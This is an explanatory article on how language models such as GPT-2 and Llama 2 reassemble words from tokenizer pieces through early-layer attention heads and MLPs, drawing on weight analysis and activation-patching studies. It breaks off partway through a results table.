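# How language models assemble words from tokens: previous-token attention and detokenization

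## Why language models have to put words back together

A language model computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Before the model receives the text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, which can be whole words, pieces of words or symbols. Most common English words have their own token, while rarer words and many names are split into several. To continue the text sensibly, the model has to process those pieces as one word, because what follows usually depends on the word and rarely on how the tokenizer cut it. *Detokenization* is the process inside a model that combines several tokens into one representation of a word or name.

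Most of what is known about this process comes from models with open weights, chiefly the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families in versions released in or before 2024. In those models, it seems to happen mainly in the early layers. Attention brings information from a word's earlier tokens to its last token, where the MLP combines it.

### How a tokenizer cuts words

The most widely used method is byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters and a large sample of text, counts which two neighbouring units occur together most often, merges that pair into a new unit, and counts again. If "t" and "h" form the most frequent pair, "th" becomes a unit, and a later round may join it to "e". The merging stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the designers chose beforehand. The tokenizer then applies the same merges, in the same order, to new text. As a result, frequent words stay whole and rare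 ones are split into pieces, as *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) describes.

Designers build the vocabulary by counting, without regard to meaning, and fix it before the model's own training begins, so the model has to work with whatever splits result. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Llama 2, a model family that Meta released in 2023. The Llama 2 tokenizer splits "northeastern" into *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*, whereas a person would split it into "north" and "eastern". Two of the four tokens, "he" and "astern", are English words, but neither contributes to the meaning. "Patrolling" becomes *pat* and *rolling*, which is worse because both pieces suggest something definite and wrong. Capitalization also changes the split. "Hawaii" is two tokens (*Hawai*, *i*) and "hawaii"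 is four (*ha*, *w*, *ai*, *i*), so one word can reach the model as two sequences with almost nothing in common.

Feucht and colleagues argue from cases like these that a model must store, somewhere in its weights, which word a sequence of tokens stands for, because no rule leads from *pat* and *rolling* to the idea of a patrol. They call this store an *implicit vocabulary*, and Kaplan and colleagues call much the same thing an inner lexicon. The argument is strong for arbitrary splits but weaker when the pieces are meaningful. "Directing" splits into *direct* and *ing*, so a model could in principle work out the meaning using general knowledge about the ending.

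Feucht and colleagues note that odd splits do little visible harm to performance, except on tests designed to expose the weakness. So models mostly succeed in putting words back together. The exceptions include poorer arithmetic and strange outputs on tokens that were rare in a model's training data, both of which *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) lists among the effects of tokenization.

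### The parts of a transformer

The models discussed here are all transformers, and this description follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. A stack of layers then processes these vectors (12 layers in the smallest GPT-2, 32 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2). Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position, and the running sum at a position is called the *residual stream*. Because layers only add to this sum, an early layer's output stays in it until a later layer adds something that cancels it.

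*Attention heads* move information from one position to another. Each layer has several, and each head has four weight matrices. The query matrix turns the vector at the current position into a query, and the key matrix turns the vector at every available position into a key. The better a key matches the query, the more attention weight its position gets. The value matrix extracts from each position the content that the head can pass on, and the output matrix writes the weighted mixture into the current position's residual stream. Leaving out a normalization step, one head adds the following to position *i*:

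$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here *x<sub>j</sub>* is the vector at position *j* when the layer begins, *d<sub>h</sub>* is the length of a query or key, and the softmax makes the weights *a<sub>ij</sub>* sum to one. The query and key determine where a head reads from, while the value and output determine what information it moves. Experimenters can change one of these without changing the other to find out which matters for a word.

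The *MLP* (also called the feed-forward network) processes each position separately. In its basic form it computes $g(xW_{in})W_{out}$, where *g* is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately; Llama models add a gating matrix. Each column of $W_{in}$ detects a pattern. When the vector $x$ matches that pattern, the corresponding *neuron* activates and adds its row of $W_{out}$ to the residual stream.

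Put these two descriptions side by side and a division of labour suggests itself. Take "Trending", split into *Trend* and *ing*. At the position of *ing*, the vector starts out as the embedding of *ing* and nothing else, and no MLP can reach over to the neighbouring position to find out what stands there. A head has to bring that in. But for any fixed set of attention weights, a head's output is just a weighted sum of separate contributions, one from each position. A response to the combination, to *Trend* and *ing* together as opposed to each on its own, calls for a nonlinear step, and the MLP supplies one. (This is a reason to expect the arrangement. It doesn't prove that trained models use it.)

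The simplest head for the job is a *previous-token head*, which reads mainly from the token immediately before the current one. Such heads became known for their role in supporting *induction heads*, which help a model continue a repeated passage. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes how an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely. In the small models where researchers first found this mechanism, it depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies information from the previous token into each token. A previous-token head can copy information from *Trend* into *ing*, but it can't put "northeastern" together by itself. It moves information one position along, so information from *n* would need three such steps, in three successive layers, to reach *astern*. The alternative is a head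 that reads from further back.

### Why the word forms at its last token

The sum in the formula runs only over positions up to and including *i* because of the causal mask. In a model that generates text from left to right, every attention weight on a later position is zero, so the attention pattern is a lower triangular matrix (*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, 2023). Each embedding depends only on its own token, and each layer adds something that depends only on the current and earlier positions. The vector at position *i* therefore never depends on a later token, however many layers the model has.

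For split words this has a blunt consequence. The vector at *n* in "northeastern" is exactly the same, in every layer, as the vector at *n* in any other text that begins the same way, whatever comes next. It cannot represent "northeastern". Feucht and colleagues make the same point with a name: a model cannot add facts about Seattle to "Space" before "Needle" has appeared, because the text might equally be about *Space Jam* or a space station. They add that this is no hard rule for what a model can anticipate. After *The*, *E* and *iff* there is not much left for the text to mean except the Eiffel Tower. Still, an anticipation of that sort rests on the tokens so far, and it would be just as strong if the text then went somewhere else. (Models such as BERT, in which attention runs in both directions, are free of the restriction.)

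The mask prevents positions before a word's last token from collecting all of its pieces. Positions after the word could collect them too, but the model first needs the whole word at the last token, because it has to predict the next token from there. For "northeastern", that prediction comes from the vector at *astern*. In Llama 2's tokenizer, the space before a word belongs to the word's first token, which marks the beginning, but nothing marks the end. The model therefore has to form the word at *astern* without any explicit sign that it is complete.

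It also helps to assemble words in early layers. An attention head can read only what other positions have computed before its own layer, so if a word took shape at layer 20, heads in earlier layers couldn't use it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this constraint and notes that a head may have to compute something itself because an earlier position computes it too late for the head to read.

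### From an observation to a hypothesis

The name "detokenization" comes from *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They changed the nonlinear function in the MLP to make individual neurons easier to interpret, then looked through the neurons of the resulting models. In the early layers they often found neurons that respond to the final token of a multi-token word, and they described this as "de-tokenization". Near the output they found the reverse, which they named "re-tokenization". For example, one neuron activates on *st* and makes *rag* more likely, which helps the model spell out "stragglers". They presented these as selected examples, called the overall picture "very preliminary", and said they had made almost no progress with early-layer neurons in ordinary models.

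In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) hypothesized that models process text in four stages, drawing on experiments in which they deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones. The first stage, detokenization, turns raw tokens into coherent entities. The middle layers then build up features of those entities, later layers convert the features into candidates for the next token, and the last layers sharpen the choice. They based the claim that early layers join the pieces of a word partly on their own measurements of attention and partly on other researchers' findings.

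In a form that experiments can test, the detokenization hypothesis makes three claims:

1. Attention heads in the early layers gather the pieces. At a word's last token they read from its other tokens and write something specific to those tokens into the residual stream. The claim fails if these heads treat pieces of the same word no differently from unrelated words, or if interference with their output leaves the word intact.
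2. MLPs turn the gathered pieces into a word. Damage to the early MLPs should then spoil the word even when attention has delivered everything. Kaplan and colleagues think of this step as retrieval from a lexicon and Busigin and Pinter as a continuous transformation; the claim as it stands covers both.
3. Later layers work on the result. Past the early layers, the vector at the last token of a split word should resemble the vector of the same word given as one token, and other parts of the model should use it as a unit.

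In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found attention heads that learn during training to attend to the ends of multi-token words. These heads copy whole words, whereas ordinary induction heads copy single tokens.

A model might gather the pieces of a word without ever fusing them. Later layers would then read each piece as needed, and the model's output could look the same. The order of operations can also differ between models. Lad and colleagues point out that the attention heads and the MLP of a layer run in parallel in Pythia models, whereas the MLP runs after the heads in GPT-2 and Llama. A Pythia MLP can therefore use attention output only from earlier layers.

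### The four tools

Nearly all the evidence rests on four techniques.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal vectors. In their 2024 work on Llama, Feucht and colleagues trained probes to identify a neighbouring token, such as the previous one, from a single vector at one layer. A successful probe shows that the vector contains this information in an easily readable form.

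The *logit lens* requires no training. It takes a vector from an earlier layer and multiplies it by the matrix the model normally applies to its final vector to score every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues used the matrix of input embeddings instead, because they wanted to identify the word at the current position rather than predict the next one. With either matrix, the method can only name tokens in the vocabulary, so it works for a whole word only if the word has its own token and the experimenters have deliberately split it into smaller ones.

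*Patchscopes* gets around that limit by having the model decode the vector into text. Kaplan's group took the vector at a word's last token and inserted it in place of X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". If the model then generates the original word, token by token, the vector contained enough information to identify it.

*Activation patching* copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Busigin and Pinter, for example, give a model "poor" split into the tokens *po* and *or*, and "error" split into *err* and *or*. They copy one component's output from the first run into the second and let the computation finish. If the second run's late-layer vector now resembles the one for "poor", that component carried information distinguishing the two words.

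Probes and the logit lens don't change the model's computation, so they can establish only a correlation between a vector and a word. A vector can contain information that no later layer uses, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from its presence alone. Patchscopes does intervene, but in a second, artificial prompt. It shows that the model can treat the vector as the word when it is inserted there. This is more than a correlation, but it doesn't show what the original run did with the vector. Only activation patching changes the run under study, so it tests cause and effect directly. How much it reveals depends on how large a part the experimenters swap, since swapping a whole layer's output reveals little about which head was responsible. Busigin and Pinter judged in June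 2026 that the evidence before their own study came mostly from correlational probing and coarse interventions. Attention weights are also limited as evidence, because a large weight shows where a head reads but not whether any later computation depends on it.

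## How attention heads find the other pieces of a word

To help assemble the word "sapiens", an attention head at the position of *iens* has to read from *sap* and little else. To pick out *sap*, the head needs to respond both to how close a token is and to whether it forms a word with *iens*. A head that favoured only close tokens would read from the previous token even when that token belonged to a different word. If the head ignored distance, it might read from a *sap* two paragraphs earlier, in a sentence about maple trees.

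Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, looked for both preferences in the weights of a trained model, mostly without running it on any text. They studied the 12 heads in the first attention layer (layer 0) of the smallest GPT-2. This layer is the easiest to analyse because its input at each position is the sum of just two vectors, one for the token and one for the position, with no information yet from the rest of the text.

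### Six terms in one attention score

GPT-2 learns an embedding *e* for every token in its vocabulary and an embedding *p* for every position up to the 1,024th, where its longest possible input ends. A normalization step divides their sum by the standard deviation σ of its entries, so the head receives

$$x_i = \frac{e_i + p_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where *e<sub>i</sub>* is the embedding of whichever token stands at position *i*. (Normalization also subtracts the mean and rescales the entries. Those operations are linear, so Kamoda and colleagues absorb them into the weight matrices, which leaves the result unchanged.)

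The head compares a query from position *i* with a key from position *j*. In GPT-2 both include a bias, a learned vector that is the same for every input. Multiplying query and key gives four products, and the two that contain the key's bias have the same value for every *j*. The softmax responds only to differences between scores, so those two have no effect. What remains is

$$s_{ij} = x_i W x_j^\top + b\,x_j^\top, \qquad W = W_Q W_K^\top, \quad b = b_Q W_K^\top$$

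The first part compares the two positions. The second ignores the current position and scores position *j* on its own, which is why Kamoda and colleagues call it the "self-assertion term". Replacing each *x* by its token and position embeddings turns the first part into four terms and the second into two:

$$s_{ij} = \underbrace{\frac{e_i W e_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}}_{T^{ee}} + \underbrace{\frac{p_i W p_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}}_{T^{pp}} + \underbrace{\frac{p_i W e_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}}_{T^{pe}} + \underbrace{\frac{e_i W p_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}}_{T^{ep}} + \underbrace{\frac{b\, e_j^\top}{\sigma_j}}_{T^{e}} + \underbrace{\frac{b\, p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}}_{T^{p}}$$

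| Term | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| $T^{ee}$ | the current token and the token at *j* |
| $T^{pp}$ | the current position and position *j* |
| $T^{pe}$ | the current position and the token at *j* |
| $T^{ep}$ | the current token and position *j* |
| $T^{e}$ | the token at *j* alone |
| $T^{p}$ | position *j* alone |

The separation isn't perfect, because each σ depends on a token and its position together. Kamoda and colleagues could still test which terms matter by subtracting one at a time from the score and measuring how much the attention weights changed. Removing $T^{ee}$, $T^{pp}$, $T^{p}$ or $T^{e}$ had a relatively large effect, while removing $T^{pe}$ or $T^{ep}$, the two terms that mix a token with a position, had a smaller effect.

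### Token affinity

The term $T^{ee}$ measures how strongly the current token draws the head's attention to another token, regardless of that token's position. Kamoda and colleagues computed it for all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, with *iens* as the current token. In head 7, *sap* scores highest and *Al* second, which form "sapiens" and "Aliens". In head 4, *sap* also scores highest for *iens*, and *Liber* scores highest for *tarian*. In head 7, the top token for *yo* is *Tok*.

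Whole words have affinities for each other too. For *Korea*, head 7 ranks *North* first and *South* third, and for *chloride*, its top eight include *aluminum*, *copper*, *vinyl* and *sodium*. So this term doesn't distinguish completing a word from completing a name or phrase.

A test over the whole vocabulary is better evidence than selected examples, because a search through 12 heads will turn up some good ones. For each possible current token, Kamoda and colleagues ranked all tokens by affinity and compared the ranking with how often each one directly preceded the current token in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. They scored the match by AUROC, which is 1 if the tokens that actually come before are at the top of the ranking and 0.5 if the ranking is random. Averaged over all current tokens, head 7 scored 0.88, ahead of head 11 (0.81), head 6 (0.79) and head 0 (0.73). Four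 heads scored below 0.5. The lowest was head 5 at 0.29, which means that it tends to give the tokens that usually come before a lower affinity than other tokens.

The averages also show that a few examples prove little. Head 4 succeeds with *sap* and *Liber* but averages only 0.69, and even head 5 ranks *Barack* fifth for *Obama*.

The test includes all pairs of adjacent tokens, and many of the most frequent pairs in English, such as "of the", are neither words nor names. A high AUROC therefore shows only that a head favours tokens that often come just before the current one, not that it specifically favours pieces of the same word.

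In head 1, by contrast, each token has its strongest affinity with itself. This appears as a bright diagonal line in Kamoda and colleagues' plot of the head's scores for a random sample of token pairs, while the plot for head 7 has no such line. Head 1 would connect *iens* to *iens*, which doesn't help in finding *sap*.

### Nearness

Two of the six terms depend on position alone (apart from the σ in their denominators), and both favour nearby tokens.

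The term $T^{p}$ rises almost in a straight line as *j* increases, so later positions score higher than earlier ones. The causal mask removes everything after the current position, so for a token at position 200, the highest remaining scores are at and just before 200. The effect resembles ALiBi, a method in which a model's designers subtract a penalty proportional to distance from the attention score, but GPT-2 learned it during training.

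The term $T^{pp}$ compares the two positions. Plotted against *j*, it forms a wave that is also high near the current position. In head 7, the sum of the two terms is highest for the nearest tokens, and the softmax almost removes the wave and concentrates the weight on the last few positions.

Kamoda and colleagues checked these predictions from the weights by running GPT-2 on real text and averaging the attention weights at position 500. Head 7 behaved much as predicted, with most of its attention on the nearest tokens. Head 1 did not match the prediction and attended mainly to the current token, because affinity affected its scores much more than position did. Its affinity scores ranged from about −50 to 100, whereas position contributed only between about −40 and 0.

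If the score depended only on position and rose with it, a head at *iens* would read mostly from *iens* itself, the nearest position available, and *sap* would come second. Affinity can offset this if *iens* scores lower with itself than with *sap*. This is another reason why heads with a bright diagonal are poor candidates for assembling words.

### How affinity and nearness combine

An example shows how large these effects are. In the smallest GPT-2 each head's queries and keys have 64 entries, so the model divides every score by √64 = 8 before applying the softmax, which then turns differences between scores into ratios between weights. Suppose *sap* has an affinity advantage of 24 over another token and the two are equal in all other respects. The ratio of their attention weights is then

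$$e^{24/8} = e^{3} \approx 20$$

The number 24 is illustrative but realistic, because head 7's affinities in the random sample range from −35 to 31.

Whether a factor of 20 is enough depends on how many other tokens there are. If *sap* has 20 times the weight of each of nine other tokens, it receives 20/29 of the attention, or about 69%. With 99 other tokens, it receives about 17%, and the rest goes to tokens unrelated to the word. If *sap* also has a positional advantage of 16 because the other tokens are further away, its weight relative to each of them grows by another factor of $e^{2} \approx 7.4$. The terms add before the exponential, so their effects multiply, giving a combined factor of about 148. With 99 other tokens, *sap* now receives about 60% of the attention.

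So the softmax acts as a loose "and". A token that is near but doesn't fit gets one factor, a token that fits but is far away gets the other, and a token that is near and fits gets the product of the two.

The term $T^{e}$ also enters this product, and it depends only on the token at *j*. It correlates with how often that token occurs in OpenWebText, at −0.68 in head 7 and −0.31 in head 1, so rarer tokens tend to get higher scores whatever the current token is. Kamoda and colleagues use frequency as a stand-in for how informative a token is, and they don't count this term as part of detokenization. It could still affect words, since it would favour *sap* over a comma or a "the" at the same distance.

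### Earlier pieces of a word in Llama 2

This decomposition doesn't carry over directly to newer models. It works because GPT-2 adds a learned position embedding to each token before the first layer, so multiplying out the score gives separate terms for tokens and positions. Llama models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Position then changes how two tokens compare but has no separate term in the score. Kamoda and colleagues point out that models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 also have no query or key biases, so they lack the terms $T^{e}$ and $T^{p}$. Since $T^{p}$ supplies part of the preference for nearby tokens in GPT-2, models without it must get that preference in another way. Busigin and Pinter suggest, but have not tested, that rotary embeddings let a head single out the neighbouring token in one step.

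The evidence for Llama 2 therefore comes from measuring attention as the model processes text. Kaplan and colleagues collected all 5,571 two-token words in 1,000 documents from WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and ran them in their original context through the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In every layer, they measured how strongly the second token attended to the first. For comparison, they also measured how strongly single-token words attended to the token before them, which belongs to a different word.

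In both cases attention to the previous token was high in the first two or three layers and then dropped sharply, by up to about 90%. The difference between the two kinds of word changed direction along the way:

| Layers of Llama 2 7B | Which words attend more to the previous token |
|---|---|
| 0 | single-token words |
| 1–2 | two-token words |
| 3–17 | single-token words |
| 18–30 | varies from layer to layer |
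| 31 | no significant difference |

With this many words, a statistical test detects even very small differences, so the layer 0 result may not mean much. The gap is far clearer in layers 1 and 2, and words of three and four tokens follow a very similar pattern. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model first gathers information from a word's earlier tokens and then largely ignores them.

The measurements fit the first half of that conclusion well, but differences in token frequency could also explain part of the gap. The token before a single-token word is often a very common one, such as "the" or "of", whereas the first piece of a split word is usually rarer. A head that simply attends more to rare tokens, as head 7 does in GPT-2, would produce some of the same gap without any sensitivity to word boundaries. The second half is harder to establish from attention weights. By layer 3,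 the second token's representation may already contain the relevant information from the first, so further attention to it would add nothing. But a single-token word may also keep attending to the word before it for other reasons, such as when a noun follows an adjective, and this would raise the comparison figure in the middle layers.

An average over a whole layer also can't show which heads are responsible. A modest rise could come from all the heads in the layer or from a few that respond strongly.

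### Heads that merge word pieces

Researchers first found specialized heads of this kind in machine translation models. In *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019) trained translation models after replacing the softmax with a function that can give a token a weight of exactly zero. Each head learned how sparse its attention should be. They inspected the sparsest heads in an English–German model with six encoder layers of eight heads, and found one in the first encoder layer that they named a "BPE-merging head", after byte-pair encoding. This head usually attends only to the current token, but when the tokenizer has split a word, it often spreads its attention over two or three neighbouring tokens of that word. It does the same with hyphenated words.

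Correia and colleagues report that this head places 99.09% of its attention inside the current token's word. A head that attended only to the current token would score 100%, so this figure alone is weak evidence that the head finds the word's other tokens. They also computed a more informative score, based on the largest share of attention that any token in a split word gave to the word's other tokens. Two heads in the model with learned sparsity reached 88.5% and 89.8%, while no head in an ordinary softmax model exceeded 80%. Some of this concentration may therefore come from the altered attention function, which neither GPT-2 nor Llama uses. Unlike those models, this one also has an encoder that reads in both directions, so the whole word need not form at its final token.

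Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, looked for such heads in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using 1,000 sentences of web text. They did not rely on attention weights, because a weight only scales the value vector that a head reads from a position, and that vector may be very short. Kamoda and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in GPT-2-medium, where the value vector at a text's first token is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. If the value vector at *sap* had average length, a head that gave 90% of its attention to the first token and 10% to *sap* would still receive about twice as much from *sap*.

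So they measured what each head contributes. After an attention layer, the vector *y* at a position is a sum of many parts: the vector that was there before, plus one part for every head and every position it reads from. The importance of one part *z<sub>j</sub>* depends on how close it lies to the whole sum:

$$\operatorname{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\max\left(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\ 0\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_k - y\rVert_1,\ 0\right)}$$

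Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A part that points away from the sum, or is far too large, counts as zero.

With this measure Ferrando and Voita gave exact definitions of two kinds of head. A previous-token head takes more than half of its influence from the previous token in at least 70% of cases. A *subword-merging head* has to meet three conditions:

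- At the second and later tokens of a word, more than half of its influence comes from earlier tokens of the same word, in at least 70% of cases.
- At the first token of a word, its total influence is no more than 0.005%, again in at least 70% of cases.
- It is not a previous-token head.

They found both subword-merging heads and previous-token heads. The subword-merging heads are in the lower layers and are among the most important heads there. Nearly all of the previous-token heads were by far the most important heads in their layers. Previous-token heads do far more than assemble words, but at the second token of a two-token word, the previous token is the missing piece, so both kinds of head can carry information from *sap* to *iens*. Unlike previous-token heads, subword-merging heads are almost inactive at the first token of a word.

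Cut-offs other than 70% and 0.005% would give longer or shorter lists of heads. Like an attention weight, the measure can't show whether a later layer uses what the head contributed, but interventions can. When Busigin and Pinter swapped the value vectors between two runs of Llama 2, the resulting word changed, while swapping the attention patterns changed very little.

### Why heads look back more for word pieces

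Detokenizing *iens* requires reading from the previous token. A word like "table" already has its own token, so there is nothing to assemble, and information from the previous word might interfere. Kamoda and colleagues therefore argue that a model has to look back selectively, turning this behaviour off for whole words. They found no mechanism for this in GPT-2's weights and leave the question to future work.

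Measurements on Llama 2 suggest that some attention heads behave differently within words than between them. Attention to the previous token in layers 1 and 2 is stronger within a word than between words, and subword-merging heads contribute almost nothing at the start of a word. In Busigin and Pinter's experiments, the output of the attention heads in layer 1 had about eight times as much effect for split words as for ordinary word pairs such as "the cat". These results don't explain how a head comes to behave differently in the two cases.

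GPT-2's tokenizer, like Llama 2's, marks the beginning of a word with a space, so a token without one, such as *iens*, usually continues a word. A head could detect this from the token's embedding alone and follow the rule "if the current token continues a word, attend more to the positions just before it". In the six-term formula, this rule would naturally belong in $T^{ep}$, the only term that lets the current token change how much another token's position counts, but $T^{ep}$ is one of the two terms that contribute little.

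Affinity is therefore the likelier source in GPT-2's first layer. The token *iens* has a strong affinity with *sap*, while a whole word often has no special connection to the token before it, so the head would look back less from a whole word without any separate rule. But affinity is just as strong between *North* and *Korea*, so a head that worked this way would respond to any familiar combination, whether or not the tokens belong to one word. This could well help the model, since "North Korea" also needs a joint representation, but it isn't the switch that Kamoda and colleagues describe.

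In Llama 2, heads attend to earlier tokens more from split words than from whole words, but only from layer 1 onwards. Layer 0 could have added something to the vector at *iens* that marks it as the continuation of a word, and heads in layer 1 could respond to that mark. This is a guess that fits the timing. Researchers could test it by removing such a mark and measuring whether the heads still attend to earlier tokens.

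A dedicated switch may also be unnecessary. Kaplan and colleagues found that single-token words also attend to preceding tokens in the earliest layers, though less than multi-token words do. The heads would then pass along some information about the previous token at almost every position, and MLPs would afterwards select what matters by responding strongly when that token and the current one form a word and weakly when they don't.

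## What attention passes on and how the MLP uses it

When a head at *or* reads from *po*, it adds a vector to the residual stream at *or*. That vector might already represent "poor", or it might record only that the previous token was *po*, so that the MLP has to combine the two tokens into the word. We can't tell which from the attention weights alone.

Busigin and Pinter directly tested what attention passes on, using activation patching in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Their results suggest that heads in layer 1 deliver only the identity of the earlier token, and that the MLP in the same layer combines it with the current one. Kaplan and colleagues think the MLP then retrieves a stored word, while Busigin and Pinter think it composes one.

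### Canonicity

To tell whether a patch helps, an experimenter needs a score for how well the model has put a word together. Busigin and Pinter used words that have their own token, so that the model can read the same word whole (*poor*) or in pieces (*po*, *or*). *Canonicity* is the cosine similarity between the two vectors this produces at the last token, late in the model:

$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(h^{(30)}_{\text{split}},\, h^{(30)}_{\text{whole}}\right)$$

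The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Busigin and Pinter chose layer 30, the second-to-last layer in Llama 2 7B, because similarity there tracked the model's predictions better than at any other layer. The relationship weakens in the final layer because that layer reshapes the vector to predict the next token.

They also checked whether the score was related to the model's behaviour. Among the 20% of split words with the highest canonicity (0.97 on average), the model's top prediction for the next token was the same as after the whole word in 78% of cases. Among the lowest 20% (0.65 on average), it was the same in only 24%. Canonicity can vary greatly between splits of the same word. For example, *sh|own* scores 0.96 and *show|n* scores 0.29.

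When Busigin and Pinter compared failed splits with the whole-word vector of a *different* word that had the same last token, the average score was still 0.44. An average of 0.65 is therefore a weaker result than it would be if failed splits usually scored near zero.

Canonicity also compares a split word's vector with the model's own vector for the whole word. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that a split word might support sensible continuations through a vector pointing in another direction, and canonicity would count that as a partial failure. Words that the tokenizer normally splits have no whole-word vector to compare with, so these experiments leave them out.

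### Two kinds of word pair

Each text in the main experiments consists only of an opening marker followed by the two tokens of one split word. Busigin and Pinter found 8,933 English words with their own token in Llama 2 and paired splits of these words whose canonicity differed by at least 0.30. Each of the resulting 12,663 pairs therefore has a successful split and a failed one.

In about half the pairs, the two members share their last token, as with *po|or*, which succeeds, and *err|or*, which fails. At *or*, both runs start from the same embedding in the same position, and an MLP has no access to other positions. Any later difference between the two vectors at *or* must therefore have entered through attention.

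The other 6,254 pairs share their first token. An invented example is *po|or* and *po|et*. Because of the causal mask, the vector at *po* is identical in both runs in every layer, so the heads can read the same information from it. The runs differ only because of the second token. If the MLP combines that token with what attention brought, the MLP output should carry the difference between the runs, and the attention output should carry very little of it.

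The separation is not quite perfect, because a head computes a different query at *et* than at *or*. It may therefore give *po* a different weight, and it may also read partly from its own position. Busigin and Pinter measured how much the attention output in layer 1 differs within such pairs. The average cosine similarity was 0.948, so the difference is small.

Their main patches copy a component's output from the successful run into the failed one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this "denoising" and explains that it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Patching in the opposite direction, "noising", tests whether the component is necessary.

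The score for a patched run is its similarity to the whole-word vector of the *successful* word. After a patch from *po|or* into *err|or*, the question is how close the vector at *or* has come to "poor", and "error" no longer matters. Busigin and Pinter express this as the share of the gap that the patch closes:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

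Here *c* is the similarity to the successful word's whole-word vector. A patch that changes nothing scores 0%, and one that makes the failed run as good as the successful run scores 100%.

### What the heads deliver

In pairs with the same last token, the failed run starts at 0.44 and the successful run reaches 0.91. Patching the attention output of layer 1 at the last token raises the failed run to 0.69:

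$$\frac{0.69 - 0.44}{0.91 - 0.44} = \frac{0.25}{0.47} \approx 53\%$$

So replacing one vector in one layer moves the result more than halfway from the wrong word to the right one.

Any replacement of the attention output would remove the information the heads had moved from *err*, and that alone might help. To check this, Busigin and Pinter patched in the attention output from an unrelated word, such as *ta|ble*, which closed only 8% of the gap. Most of the effect therefore depends on the new information about *po*.

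Replacing the entire residual stream at *or* after layer 1, which includes everything from layer 0 and the MLPs, closes only 60.5% of the gap. This is probably because later heads at *or* still read *err* from the first position and pull the vector back towards the wrong word. The 53% closed by layer 1 attention alone should therefore be compared with 60.5% rather than 100%, which makes it a large share.

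The mechanism is fairly concentrated. Llama 2 7B has 32 heads in each layer, but patching only heads 24, 27 and 28 closes 39% of the gap, and patching head 27 alone closes 17%.

Swapping the value vectors between the two runs changes the resulting word, while swapping the attention patterns does very little. The second result leaves open whether it matters where these heads attend. If a head gives the first token 70% of its attention in both runs, swapping the patterns changes nothing, even though the head would be useless if it didn't attend to that token. Even a better pattern could hardly bring the failed run closer to "poor", because that run contains no *po* to read from. To test whether the heads need to attend to the earlier token, one would have to block that attention.

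The similarity of the heads' outputs is better evidence about what they pass on. Busigin and Pinter compared the outputs at the last token for words with the same first token and for words with different first tokens:

| Output in layer 1 | Same first token | Different first token |
|---|---|---|
| All heads together | 0.948 | 0.739 |
| Head 24 | 0.923 | 0.214 |
| Head 27 | 0.998 | 0.144 |
| Head 28 | 0.834 | 0.231 |

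Head 27 writes almost exactly the same direction after *po* whatever the second token is, and a very different one after another first token. If it had already assembled "poor", its output for *po|or* and *po|et* would have to point in different directions. So what it passes on is a record of the first token. (Cosine similarity ignores length. A head could still write that record more strongly for a second token that has a high affinity with the first.)

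The figure of 0.739 for all heads together shows that much of what the layer's attention writes is similar for every word. This common part hides how specific the three heads are, so it helps to look at single heads.

Layer 1 attention also reads from the previous token in ordinary text, so Busigin and Pinter tested whether the effect is specific to split words. They built 1,000 two-word sequences and paired those with the same second word, such as "the cat" and "a cat". Two separate words have no whole-word vector, so they instead measured similarity to the successful or source run's own vector at layer 30. Patching layer 1 attention closed 6.2% of the gap for these sequences and 50.8% for split words.

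Each percentage is a share of the final difference between the two runs, whatever the size of that difference. Little of it passes through layer 1 attention for "cat", compared with a large part for split words, but the previous word can still influence "cat" even when this share is low.

### What the MLP adds

In pairs with the same first token, the result is reversed. Patching the layer 1 attention output closes 1% of the gap, as expected when the pair's two attention outputs are nearly identical. Patching the layer 1 MLP output closes 52%, compared with 12% for a control that uses an MLP output from an unrelated word.

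Canonicity could rise without changing what the model predicts, so Busigin and Pinter compared the next-token predictions of each run with those after the whole word. "Same top token" is the share of cases in which the most likely next token is the same. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

| Run | Attention patch: same top token | Attention patch: KL | MLP patch: same top token | MLP patch: KL |
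|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed split | 3.5% | 3.75 | 1.9% | 4.14 |
| Patched from an unrelated word | 3.9% | 3.49 | 2.9% | 3.68 |
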